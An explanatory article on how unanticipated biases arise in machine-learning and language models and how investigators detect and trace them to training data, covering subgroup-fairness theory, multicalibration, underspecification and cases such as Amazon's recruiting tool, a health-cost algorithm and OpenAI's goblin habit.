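# Unanticipated bias in AI systems and how it is traced to training data

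## What an unanticipated bias is and where it can enter a model

An unanticipated bias in an artificial intelligence (AI) system is one that the people who built or tested it did not think to look for. Bias here means a systematic shift in a model's outputs caused by some attribute of the input or its context. Developers build most AI systems today with machine learning, fitting a model to a large body of examples, called the training data, rather than writing out rules. The model learns whatever regularities help it match those examples, including some that nobody wanted or noticed.

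Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, had seven language models (systems that learn from text and produce it) screen job candidates, approve loans and admit students. Some of the models' decisions shifted with gender and race, which earlier researchers had tested by hand. Some also shifted with Spanish fluency and the formality of an applicant's writing, which those researchers had not tested. One model, QwQ-32B, offered interviews about 4 percentage points more often when a résumé showed stronger Spanish. This difference establishes that the model has a bias, but tracing the bias to its origin requires different evidence.

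### Two meanings of "unknown unknown"

Writers on AI often call unanticipated biases "unknown unknowns", borrowing Donald Rumsfeld's phrase for things people do not know that they do not know. The phrase has two easily confused uses in this field.

*This is how AI bias really happens*, a 2019 MIT Technology Review article by the journalist Karen Hao, explains why bias is hard to fix. Developers may not see the effects of their choices about data until much later, and by then "it's hard to retroactively identify where that bias came from" (reprinted in Biometric Update's *AI bias creep is a problem that's hard to fix*). Hao also explained why routine testing misses the problem. Developers usually split one dataset at random, train on one part and test on the other. If the whole dataset has few dark-skinned faces, so does the test portion, and a poor result on those faces barely changes the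 overall score.

A separate test set can underrepresent the same groups as the training data. *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (Suresh and Guttag, 2019) cites two widely used face benchmarks in which dark-skinned women made up 7.4% and 4.4% of the images. A system could fail on every image of a dark-skinned woman in the second benchmark and still score above 95%.

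The technical use of "unknown unknown" comes from *Beat the Machine*, a 2011 paper by Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost on finding the faults of classifiers, which are models that sort cases into categories. A classifier typically gives each answer a confidence score. A wrong answer with a low score is a known unknown, because the low score was a sign that the answer might be wrong. An unknown unknown, or more plainly a "confident error", is a wrong answer with a high score.

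Confident errors are hard to find in practice. Attenberg and colleagues describe a firm that screens web pages for hate speech, which makes up less than 0.1% of pages. If the firm's classifier is right 95% of the time on both hateful and harmless pages, a reviewer who picks pages at random would have to read about 20,000 to find one hateful page that the classifier had passed as harmless. Firms therefore tend to send reviewers the cases on which the classifier is least certain, which excludes its confident errors.

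*Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2016), which also presents a method of searching for such errors, illustrates the idea with cats and dogs. In the training images, all the dogs are black and all the cats are white or brown. Nose shape and whiskers would help to tell the animals apart, but colour alone separates the two classes perfectly, so a model may rely only on colour. Such a model would label a white dog a cat with high confidence. Colour here is a shortcut, meaning a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has no proper bearing on the task.

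The technical definition of the phrase depends on the model's scores, while Hao's, which is the one that matters for unanticipated bias, depends on what people know. The white dog fits both if the developers never thought about coat colour. If they knew that the training set had no white dogs, they could have predicted the confident error, and it would fit only the technical definition. A hiring model that favours Spanish speakers may give no single answer that a reviewer could mark as wrong, in which case it could fit only Hao's definition.

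### Unknown to whom

A bias can be unknown to a system's developers but obvious to its users. *Improving Fairness in Machine Learning Systems* (Holstein, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) draws on interviews with 35 people on 25 product teams at 10 large companies, followed by a survey of 267 practitioners. In it, a developer of image-captioning software describes complaints from customers that the software misidentified major celebrities from some countries. The customers could see the errors at a glance, but nobody on the team knew what all of the celebrities looked like, so the developers struggled even to choose the images that would fix the problem.

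The survey suggests that this was common. In it, 51% of respondents rated it at least "very" accurate that their teams often discovered serious issues only after release. Among respondents whose teams had found no fairness problems, 80% suspected that some existed undetected. One engineer described releasing the model, "and then you'll know if there's fairness issues if someone raises hell online". These figures are several years old. They also don't measure the industry as a whole, because Holstein and colleagues recruited through contacts and sought out teams that had already had bad press. The researchers thought that, if anything, they had reached people unusually motivated to address the problem.

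### Bias without unfairness

Danks and London (2017) observed in *Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems* that some writers use "bias" as a neutral description and others as an accusation, which confuses debate about what to do. Danks and London use it to mean deviation from a standard, which may be statistical or moral. Arcuschin and colleagues similarly distinguish a systematic shift in decisions, which an experiment can measure, from unfairness, which depends on the task. For example, a preference for Spanish speakers is reasonable when the job involves Spanish-speaking clients but hard to defend otherwise.

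Whether a skew in the training data is unfair can depend on the system's purpose. Waters and Honenberger (2025), in *AI biases as asymmetries*, argue that many AI biases are benign, and give the example of a model trained on American loan records from 1931 to 2023. Those records come partly from a financial system that discriminated against women and non-white borrowers. The skew accurately describes past lending, but it may be unfair to use it to decide who gets a loan now.

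Not everyone defines bias neutrally. Abeba Birhane's entry on algorithmic bias in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science includes prejudice and injustice in the definition, and reports the criticism that abstract talk of bias makes harm look like an accident for which nobody is responsible. That criticism is a fair warning about how people respond once a bias is found. The neutral definition works better for the search itself, because investigators have to detect a shift before anyone can judge it, and a search limited to recognised injustices would miss other shifts. An unanticipated bias may still have been foreseeable, since a team can miss something it had every reason to check.

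### Where a bias can enter

Bias can enter before anyone gathers data, when developers decide what a model should predict. Hao gives the example of a credit card company that wants to estimate "creditworthiness" and must choose between maximising profit and maximising repaid loans. If subprime lending is profitable, a model built to maximise profit will recommend it. Bias can also enter through the choice of training examples. Suresh and Guttag note that about 45% of the images in ImageNet, a dataset widely used to train image classifiers, came from the United States, compared with 1% from China and 2.1% from India. Classifiers trained on it did worse at recognising some categories, such as "bridegroom", in images from Pakistan or India.

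Bias can enter a model through labels, the answers attached to training examples that many models learn from. Developers often have no record of the quantity they care about, so they use a proxy, a recorded quantity that stands in for it, such as arrests for crime or grade averages for success at university. According to Suresh and Guttag, a proxy does more damage when it relates to the real quantity differently in different groups than when it is only noisy, because random errors cancel out given enough data. For example, police watch some neighbourhoods more closely than others, so the same amount of crime leads to more arrests in those neighbourhoods. Past human decisions are proxies too. Amazon's recruiting tool, for instance, learned from hiring records that favoured men.

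Bias can enter a language model through filtering, when developers discard much of the web text they have collected as toxic or low in quality. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, surveyed 55 technical reports on language models and tested the filters they describe. The filters reduced harmful content but also left groups vulnerable to discrimination less represented in the remaining text. Quality filters modelled on Wikipedia and similar sources tend to favour writing from wealthy, educated, urban areas, according to research cited in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026). *Data Caricatures* (2025) notes that a list of banned words used to clean C4, a large web corpus, disproportionately removes African American Language.

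Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, measured how filtering affects particular groups. They ran four filters over web sentences and compared the results for sentences that at least one filter had flagged. Among these, a list of sexual vocabulary caught 76.8% of the sentences that mentioned transgender people and 48.5% of those that mentioned cisgender people. A list of slurs showed a slight difference in the opposite direction, catching 3.5% and 5.7% respectively. Two student annotators would have kept 88.5% of the filtered sentences they read, but this figure does not apply to the web as a whole because the researchers deliberately over-represented sentences on which the automated systems disagreed. These figures do not measure how a model trained on the remaining text would behave. Filtering makes an investigator's work harder because deleted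 text leaves no mark in the finished dataset, so a person who inspects only that dataset finds a shortage with no visible cause.

Pretraining, the first and largest stage of a language model's training, teaches it to predict text from broad data such as web pages. Fine-tuning then shapes its behaviour using a smaller, chosen set of data. Later training can hide an earlier bias without removing it. Birhane's entry cites work by Valentin Hofmann and colleagues, who found that language models made racist associations based on African American dialect even when nobody mentioned race. They also found that training on human feedback hid the overt attitudes but left the covert ones in place.

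**Preference data and reward signals.** Much of this feedback is preference data, records of which of two responses a person or a model judged better. Developers use these records to train a reward model, which scores responses. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model so that its responses get higher scores, called the reward signal. Biases can enter through the judgments or the scoring. A reward model can also inherit biases from pretraining, because it is usually built from a pretrained language model.

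Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, studied ten reward models built on two families of language model, Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma. When scoring one-word answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, a Gemma-based reward model rated variants of "Love" highest and a Llama-based one rated variants of "Freedom" highest, although the same developer had trained both on the same preference data. The underlying pretrained models differed in the same way, and the difference persisted when the researchers trained new reward models on identical data. Examining only the preference data would therefore have missed the source of the bias. The result narrows the origin to pretraining, but Llama and Gemma differ in more than their training text, so the comparison doesn't show which documents, if any, are responsible.

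### Discovery and tracing

Researchers can show that a bias exists before they have made much progress in tracing its cause. They discover the bias by changing an attribute, or comparing cases that differ in it, and finding that the outputs shift. Tracing it means finding out what produced it. In VentureBeat's *The intractable challenge of bias in AI* (2021), Rumman Chowdhury, who worked on the ethics of machine learning at Twitter, said of the rightward tilt of the company's recommendation algorithm, "We are not entirely sure why it is happening."

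OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a harmless case and the whole course of its investigation. In November 2025, users complained that a new model, GPT-5.1, was oddly overfamiliar, and staff began checking its verbal habits. They discovered the bias because a safety researcher who had run into a few "goblins" had a hunch and asked them to count that word too. Its use had risen by 175%.

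Tracing the habit took until the following spring. OpenAI staff noticed that an optional "Nerdy" personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. They then compared training outputs with and without creature words, and found that the reward signal for that personality scored the creature versions higher in 76.2% of the datasets they examined. The habit had also spread to responses without the Nerdy setting. OpenAI's explanation is that outputs containing the rewarded words from one stage of training went into the fine-tuning data for another.

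What would prove such an account? An origin is the part of the data or training process without which the bias would be absent or weaker, so the test is to change that part and see whether the bias changes. Write B(D) for the size of the bias in a model trained on data D, for example the gap in interview rates between résumés with and without Spanish. A subset S of the data is an origin if retraining without it gives a smaller gap:

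|B(D without S)| < |B(D)|

The same test applies to a filter or a reward signal. If the fault is that something is missing, as with the white dogs, the change to make is to add it.

An invented example from Suresh and Guttag shows how adding data can distinguish two biases that otherwise look alike. An engineer finds that a smile detector misses more smiles on women's faces, collects more pictures of women, and sees the errors fall. A colleague whose model rates female job candidates as less suitable tries the same remedy and sees no improvement. More data helped the detector because it had lacked pictures of women, but the hiring model had learned from human ratings, a distorted proxy for actual qualification, and more ratings of the same kind added more of the same distortion.

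The test can miss a cause. If two parts of the data are each enough to produce a bias, removing either one alone may leave the bias intact, and an investigator could wrongly rule out both. A successful repair can also mislead, because it may not change what caused the bias. GPT-5.5 had already begun training when OpenAI found out why its models mentioned goblins, so the company added an instruction to its coding tool's prompt to prevent the mentions. The instruction suppresses the words but doesn't change the trained habit. For later training, OpenAI removed the reward signal and filtered creature words from the data. These are the right kind of change, but because OpenAI made both at once, the result can't show how much each contributed. OpenAI's post gives no goblin counts for a model trained that way.

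## Theory: why no list of biases to test can be complete

Results from statistics and computer science show why a team cannot list every bias its system could have and test for each one before release. They also show that searching a huge number of groups for bias is often practical, provided that the groups are large and somebody recorded the attributes that define them.

### Counting groups and cases

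Suppose a lender records yes-or-no attributes of its applicants, such as whether they own a home. To define a group, the lender can require a yes on each attribute, require a no, or ignore it, so d attributes define 3^d groups, including the group of all applicants. Two attributes give 9 groups, 10 give 59,049 and 20 give about 3.5 billion.

Each test needs enough cases to separate a real gap from chance. A standard formula gives the number of cases, n, needed in each of two equal groups to detect a gap of size δ between their approval rates, when both rates are near p:

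n ≈ 2p(1 − p)(z₁ + z₂)² / δ²

Here z₁ depends on the false-alarm rate the team will tolerate, and z₂ on the test's statistical power, its chance of detecting a real gap. At the usual settings of 5% false alarms and 80% power, z₁ is 1.96 and z₂ is 0.84. Detecting a 3-percentage-point gap when approval rates are near 50% takes about 4,400 cases per group.

That figure is for a single test. If the team ran 59,049 tests at the 5% level on an unbiased system, it could expect about 2,950 false alarms. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests. This raises z₁ to about 4.92 for 10 attributes and 6.75 for 20.

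| Attributes | Tests | Cases needed per group | Cases needed to fill every smallest group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4,400 | 8,800 |
| 10 | 59,049 | 18,500 | 19 million |
| 20 | 3.5 billion | 32,000 | 34 billion |

With the Bonferroni correction, going from one test to 3.5 billion multiplies the cases needed per group by only about seven. But the groups shrink as attributes are combined. If each attribute independently splits the population in half, a group defined by 10 attributes contains one person in 1,024, and a group defined by 20 contains about one in a million. The last figure in the table is about four times the number of people alive. Comparing each group with everyone else, instead of with a group of its own size, would roughly halve these numbers, and Bonferroni is stricter than necessary when groups overlap, but neither point makes the plan workable. A team can make up for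 the shortage of people by writing artificial applications, but it still has to run the model on them and think of the attributes to vary.

If a group is small enough, a test cannot find a statistically significant disparity even when the system treats every member as badly as possible. Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025), in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, call this a "resolution limit". If a system rejects 90% of the population and every member of a group, the group needs at least 35 members for the result to be significant at the 5% level. In a simulation in *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026), the test detected a planted 15-point gap in about 9% of runs when the group had 5 members and in about 95% when it had 120. The paper recommends treating a group that fails to reach significance as unresolved, which is sounder than concluding that the system treats it fairly.

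The groups with the largest apparent gaps can therefore be the ones with the least evidence. In *KAISEN* (2026), an audit of models that predict patients' risk of disease, the largest gaps appeared in combinations of attributes. For race combined with insurance type, the difference in error rates averaged 0.70 across diseases. But the smallest combinations contained only 30 to 45 patients, and the audit had not planned significance tests for them, so it does not present these gaps as findings. Some of the difference may be noise, since dividing patients into more and smaller groups widens the largest gap by chance alone.

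### Fair on each attribute, unfair on combinations

Testing one attribute at a time would keep the list short, but it can miss bias against combinations of attributes. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) gives the hypothetical example of a classifier that accepts only black men and white women, in a population where the four combinations of race and gender are equally common.

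| Acceptance rate | Men | Women | Men and women together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| White | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Black and white together | 50% | 50% | 50% |

A classifier can reject every black woman and every white man yet show no gap when tested by race alone or by gender alone. Kearns and colleagues call this "fairness gerrymandering", after the practice of drawing electoral districts to favour one party, though in a classifier it can happen without anyone intending it.

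To search for such groups, they score the unfairness to a group g as

(share of the population in g) × |overall acceptance rate − acceptance rate in g|

Each of the four combinations scores 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125, while men, women, black people and white people each score 0. An auditor then looks for the group with the highest score.

This search is a learning problem. If an auditor can find a simple rule that predicts the classifier's decisions from people's protected attributes, the auditor has found a group that the classifier treats differently. In the example, the rule "accepted if a black man" is correct for three of the four combinations, or 75% of people, whereas any rule based on race alone or gender alone is correct for only 50%. Kearns and colleagues proved that finding such a group and learning such a rule are equally hard, which let them apply known results about learning. Under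 standard assumptions in complexity theory, there are populations for which no algorithm can reliably find the mistreated group in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. This holds even for groups defined by simple combinations of yes-or-no attributes. Unlimited data would not remove the difficulty, because it comes from the computing time required.

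A worst-case result shows that some audits are intractable, but leaves open whether typical ones are. Everyday methods such as logistic regression often solve learning problems that are hard in the worst case, so by the same equivalence they can often find mistreated groups too. *Near-Optimal Cryptographic Hardness of Learning With Homogeneous Halfspaces Under Gaussian Marginals* (2026) slightly weakens this argument by extending the hardness results to groups defined by a cut-off on a weighted sum of attributes, even when the attributes follow ordinary bell curves. An audit can therefore be hard even when the population is ordinary, although the pattern of decisions may still have to be unusual.

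Experiments on real data partly support both sides. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2018), in *An Empirical Study of Rich Subgroup Fairness for Machine Learning*, trained models on four datasets to equalise false-positive rates (how often a model wrongly predicts "yes") on each protected attribute separately. They then searched for combinations of attributes that the models still treated differently. In three datasets, much more unfairness remained than in models trained to be fair to combinations as well. In the fourth, which concerned law students, models trained for fairness on single attributes were also largely fair to combinations. The law data had few protected attributes, but so did a dataset on adult incomes where unfairness to combinations was clear, so having few attributes does not guarantee that fairness on each will extend to combinations.

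The search also helped repair the model. On data about crime in American communities, the worst score began at 0.026, equivalent to a 26-point gap in false-positive rates for a group making up a tenth of the population. Training the model to reduce the gaps for groups the search found cut the score below 0.005, but its error rate rose from 12% to 16%. Any gap the search finds is real in the data searched, but the researchers point out that a practical search can fail without any sign of failure, so finding no gap does not show that none exists.

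### The reply from multicalibration

Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, offer a way to protect a vast number of groups without a person inspecting each one. Their method applies to models that predict probabilities. Such a model is calibrated if its probabilities match what happens. For example, about 70% of the borrowers it gives a 70% chance of repaying should repay. The model is multicalibrated if this also approximately holds within every group in a chosen collection, including groups that overlap.

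The algorithm starts with any set of predictions, looks for a group and a predicted value where the prediction is off, corrects it, and repeats until it finds no more violations. The number of training cases it needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups. Going from 10 attributes to 20 therefore doubles that logarithmic term, even though it multiplies the number of groups by 59,049. Running time, however, grows in proportion to the number of groups unless they have structure that the algorithm can exploit. In the worst case, multicalibration is as hard as the learning problem behind fairness gerrymandering.

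Improving precision also takes more data for multicalibration than for ordinary calibration. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) shows that, up to logarithmic factors, halving the remaining error takes about eight times as many cases for multicalibration when the collection of groups can grow with the precision demanded, compared with about four times as many for ordinary calibration. Multicalibration may be easier to achieve in practice. *Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration* (2026) cites experiments in which, on some benchmarks, models trained for ordinary calibration ended up better multicalibrated than models trained with some data held back for a dedicated correction step.

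These methods can cover billions of groups without the billions of people the table above calls for because they ignore small groups or give them little weight. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues guarantee calibration only for groups above a minimum size. The score that Kearns and colleagues use multiplies each gap by the group's share of the population, so a 50-point gap affecting one person in 1,024 scores about 0.0005. Ferrara and colleagues quote the objection that this may leave small groups unprotected even when a model treats them very unfairly. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) describes the resulting choice between relying on estimates too noisy to mean anything and lowering the standard of fairness until the estimates become possible. Better algorithms cannot settle that choice because it is partly a moral one.

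Multicalibration also assumes that the recorded outcome is correct. If a hospital's records use cost as a proxy for medical need, a multicalibrated model will predict cost accurately for every group, but its predictions may still be a poor measure of need. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues state that their method does not address unfair data.

### Attributes that never reach the list

Every method so far needs someone to choose the groups. Testing every conceivable group would be meaningless, because any imperfect classifier is "unfair" to the set of people it misjudged. The auditor must therefore choose a class of groups, usually defined by recorded attributes, and even a thorough search will miss any bias outside that class. The auditor may not even know what information a model uses. Kearns and colleagues give the example of a credit-scoring company that has bought consumer data.

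This gap matters most for systems that read free text. The counting argument assumes a fixed number of attributes, d, but a job application has no fixed set of attributes. Spanish fluency and formality of writing, two of the attributes that shifted decisions in the experiments by Arcuschin and colleagues, could be tested only after a person or program had thought of them. Language models can now propose such attributes automatically, but the longer list is still incomplete.

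Testing on random inputs does not depend on a list, but it is slow to reach rare conditions. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, considers a model that misbehaves only on a fraction ε of the test inputs. A tester needs about ln(1/η)/ε random tries to have a probability of at least 1 − η of finding one such input. If a driving model fails only in snow, and snow appears in one test drive in 1,000, a tester needs about 3,000 drives for a 95% chance of encountering snow at least once, while a customer in a snowy region would meet the failure on nearly every trip.

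Choosing test inputs strategically helps only if the tester knows something about where problems are likely to be. *Fairness Auditing* (2026) cites an earlier proof that, when a model could be almost any function of its inputs, no strategy for choosing queries beats random sampling. Auditors who assume nothing about the model therefore have no guarantee of doing better than random sampling. Real models are more regular than arbitrary functions, which is why hunches and targeted searches do find biases.

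### Equal scores, different models

Results from even a good list of tests are weaker evidence about the next model a team trains than they seem. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training process underspecified when it could produce many models that score equally well on the usual test data but differ in other ways. Arbitrary choices determine which of these models the team gets.

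They illustrate the idea with an epidemic forecast. In the standard equations, early case numbers grow at a rate of β − 1/D, where β is the rate at which infected people pass on the disease and D is the number of days they stay infectious. A β of 0.3 with a D of 5 gives a growth rate of 0.1 per day, and so does a β of 0.2 with a D of 10. The two versions fit the early data equally well, but the first implies that about 6% of the population will be infected at the peak, and the second about 15%.

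The same thing happens with bias. D'Amour and colleagues trained the language model BERT five times on the same text, changing only the random seed, a number that sets arbitrary details such as the model's starting values. They then fine-tuned each copy 20 times to judge how similar two sentences are. The resulting 100 models performed about equally well, scoring between 0.87 and 0.90.

To measure gender bias, the researchers compared how similar each model rated "a doctor is walking" to "a woman is walking" and to "a man is walking", and did the same for other occupations. They then correlated these differences with the real share of women in each occupation. The correlation was 0.3 for some models and 0.7 for others, and a model's ordinary test score did little to predict it. Scores on another test, of social stereotypes, varied more among the five original copies of BERT than among the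 top six models on that test's public leaderboard, which differed in size, design and training data.

These experiments show that the results of a bias test apply only to the model tested. A team that retrains on the same data has to test again, because the new model may have a bias that the old one lacked. BERT is tiny by current standards, however, and the experiments don't show how much the seed matters in today's largest models.

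Underspecification also complicates tracing. If an investigator removes suspect data, retrains once with a new seed and sees the bias shrink, the new seed alone might explain the change. A fair comparison needs several models trained with the data and several trained without it.

### Why behaviour does not reveal an origin

The outputs that reveal a bias may not be enough to identify the model that produced them. *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (2026) reports experiments in which auditors accurately estimated a model's fairness even though several different models fitted all the answers they had received. Tracing the bias to the training data is harder still, because different datasets can produce the same model behaviour.

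Suppose a hiring model learns from the records of two employers, equal in size and with equal shares of Spanish speakers, but its input doesn't identify the employer. In one version of the data, the first employer hired Spanish speakers 20 percentage points more often than other applicants, and the second had no preference. In the other version, both employers favoured Spanish speakers by 10 points. The model learns an average preference of 10 points either way, so nobody can tell from its answers which version it learned from. Retraining it without the first employer's records would reveal the difference, because the preference would vanish in the first version and stay at 10 points in the second.

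Such a removal works because the cause is concentrated in one part of the data. Influence may instead be spread over many examples, so that the bias reflects a general tendency in the data rather than a few identifiable documents. If a million documents contributed equally to a 4-point bias, removing 10,000 of them would reduce it by 0.04 points. By the formula given earlier, detecting a change that small would take about 25 million independent decisions from each of the two models.

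Causes can also interact. For example, one source might teach a model to associate Spanish with certain universities, and another might teach it that graduates of those universities make good employees. If the bias depends on both associations, removing either source eliminates all 4 points, so the two sources seem to account for 8 points in total. Removing sources one at a time can therefore overstate their effects as well as miss them. Testing every combination of just 20 sources would mean training more than a million models.

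Some possible causes almost always occur together. D'Amour and colleagues met this problem in genetics, where people tend to inherit certain variants as a set. They built 1,000 models to predict pressure inside the eye, each using different variants from the same sets. The models performed about equally well on British test data, but their accuracy varied far more on people from other backgrounds. No one could tell from the British data which variants mattered. To trace a bias, an investigator needs cases in which one suspected cause is present without the other, and the training data may contain few or none.

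The cause may also be an attribute that nobody recorded. If the hiring records in the invented example had not included the employer, the investigator could not have known which records to remove. The data that causes a bias may also look irrelevant to it, since a model can pick up a trait from another model's outputs on an unrelated subject.

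## Reports from systems in use and from the people around them

Many well-known biases were discovered because somebody who built, used or studied a system noticed something odd. Such reports aren't limited to attributes chosen in advance, so they can reveal biases that planned tests miss. But the people who notice a bias often can't see the training data, so they can rarely trace the cause very far.

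### Amazon's recruiting tool

A widely retold case about hiring rests largely on one news story, *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018), which relied on five anonymous sources familiar with the project. They said Amazon began building the tool in 2014 to rate job applicants from one to five stars. A team in Edinburgh, which grew to about a dozen people, made 500 models for particular jobs and locations and taught each one to recognise about 50,000 terms from past applicants' résumés.

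By 2015 Amazon had realised that the tool did not treat men and women alike when scoring applicants for technical jobs. The models marked down résumés that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and those of graduates from two women's colleges. They favoured verbs more common on male engineers' résumés, such as "executed" and "captured". Amazon's staff found the bias within about a year, but the public learned of it only in October 2018. Dastin does not report what led to the discovery.

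Dastin attributes the bias to the résumés the models learned from, which were sent to Amazon over ten years and came mostly from men. That is plausible but incomplete, because a shortage of women in the data does not always teach a model to prefer men. Whether it does depends in large part on what the model learns to predict.

Suppose 800 men and 200 women had applied to Amazon and it had hired 10% of each. These equal hiring rates would not lead a model that predicts whom Amazon would hire to score women lower. A model that scores applicants by their resemblance to past recruits could still do so, because 80 of the 100 recruits were men. If Amazon had instead hired 10% of the men and 5% of the women, both models would favour men.

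Dastin's story doesn't establish which of these descriptions fits Amazon's tool. Amazon declined to discuss the technology's problems, and neither the training data nor the size of the bias became public. Other accounts infer the missing details. *Why Amazon's Automated Hiring Tool Discriminated Against Women*, a commentary from the American Civil Liberties Union, suggests that the tool marked down certain colleges because "presumably" few of Amazon's engineers had attended them.

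Amazon edited the models to make them neutral towards the terms it had found, but Dastin's sources said the models might still discriminate in other ways. The company disbanded the team by early 2017. In *AI is reinventing hiring*, Castilla writes that Amazon scrapped the tool because of the bias. Dastin's sources said the models also had a more basic problem, as they often recommended unqualified people and gave almost random results.

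It is also unclear whether the tool kept anyone from getting a job. Amazon said its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, but did not dispute that they had looked at its recommendations.

### The health-cost algorithm

Outside researchers traced a bias much further when they obtained the records behind a commercial health algorithm. Hospitals and insurers use such algorithms to choose patients for programmes that offer extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. By industry estimates, these tools score about 200 million Americans a year.

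Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied 6,079 Black patients and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The hospital automatically identified patients with risk scores in the top 3% for its programme and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th percentile. The researchers compared each patient's score with the illnesses that doctors recorded over the following year.

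Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. At the cut-off for automatic selection, they had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients. The researchers simulated replacing healthier white patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it until the two were equally ill. This raised the Black share of the selected group from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation used hindsight, relying on illnesses that a real algorithm would have had to predict.

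The algorithm predicted the cost of a patient's care the following year as a proxy for medical need. Earlier checks missed its bias because it did not use race as an input and its cost predictions were about equally accurate for Black and white patients. At the median score, for example, care cost $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients. But among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, care for Black patients cost an average of $1,801 less per year, so accurate cost predictions understated their need.

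The Society of Actuaries had already evaluated ten widely used algorithms, including this one, but had measured how accurately they predicted costs. By that measure, the algorithm showed almost no racial bias. Doctors' judgment did not correct much of the problem. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that chose at random among patients with similar scores, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

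To see how much the choice of label mattered, Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models on the same patients and inputs. One predicted total cost, one avoidable cost (from emergency visits and hospital stays), and one the number of active chronic conditions. The table describes the 3% of patients whom each model ranked highest.

| What the model predicted | Black patients in the top 3% | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% |
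|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Training the model to predict illness instead of cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the top group. Because the researchers changed nothing else about the training, this is strong evidence that the cost label was a source of the bias. However, the model that predicted illness was worse at finding the most expensive patients. Whether that matters depends on whether the programme exists to save money or to treat the sickest people.

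The algorithm's manufacturer then repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million insured patients and calculated that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same risk scores. Working with the researchers, it tried a label that combined health with cost, and the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

Obermeyer and colleagues traced the bias to a particular choice in the training data, but they did not establish why Black patients cost less. They list several possible reasons from earlier research, including difficulty getting to appointments, mistrust of the health system and discrimination by doctors. They also cite a trial in which Black patients accepted more preventive care when randomly assigned a Black doctor. They could not tell from their own data how much each reason contributed.

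The researchers offered other organisations free help to remove bias from health algorithms, according to *Research Insights*, a summary from NIHCM, a health research foundation that funded the study. Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm* reports that eight of the top American health insurers, two major hospitals and the Society of Actuaries declined to comment. The published study did not name the algorithm. It described the new label as a first step towards a future version, so the 84% reduction doesn't show what happened to patients afterwards.

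Researchers have since used the case to test other methods. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* reports that a tool called AEquity could identify the least biased label without a full study, using a sample of 1,024 patients, about 3% of the available data. This would make a suspect label easier to check, but somebody would still have to suggest alternative labels and record the patients' race. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* revisits the case to examine how the choice of inputs, as well as the label, affects which patients an algorithm selects.

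### OpenAI's goblins

OpenAI's account of why its models kept mentioning goblins traces a harmless bias through more stages of training than either of the previous cases. The account gives summary figures but not the data behind them, and outside coverage such as The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* relies on it.

When OpenAI first counted creature words after the launch of GPT-5.1, it found that use of "goblin" had risen 175% and use of "gremlin" 52%. It did not consider the increases especially alarming. Neither evaluations nor training metrics had shown a problem. A few months later, staff and users noticed a larger increase with GPT-5.4, which prompted another analysis.

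The Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin", which works out to about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT. OpenAI reasoned that the word would have spread more evenly if the models were only following an internet trend.

The concentration alone does not show that training caused the pattern. OpenAI instructed the Nerdy personality to use playful language, and acknowledges that this explains part of the pattern. People who choose a nerdy style might also ask more questions about fantasy games.

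OpenAI compared training outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that didn't. The Nerdy reward signal scored the outputs with these words higher in 76.2% of the datasets. Users' choice of topic can't explain this result, because the task was the same. If these words had no effect on the score, we would expect a figure nearer half. OpenAI did not publish the number of datasets or how much higher the scores were, so readers can't judge how strongly the signal influenced the model.

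OpenAI had applied this reward only when the model was using the Nerdy personality, yet the model also mentioned the creatures without it. The company tracked how often these mentions occurred during training, both with and without the Nerdy instructions. The two rates rose by nearly the same proportion. For example, if mentions tripled from 1% to 3% of Nerdy responses, they might also have tripled from 0.01% to 0.03% of other responses. One would expect this if a habit learned with the Nerdy personality had carried over to other responses.

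OpenAI attributes the habit's persistence to a feedback loop in which rewarded outputs were reused as fine-tuning data. A search of the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". It also found mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons and frogs, though most of the mentions of frogs were justified. The search confirms that the material for such a loop existed, but doesn't measure how much these examples added to the habit.

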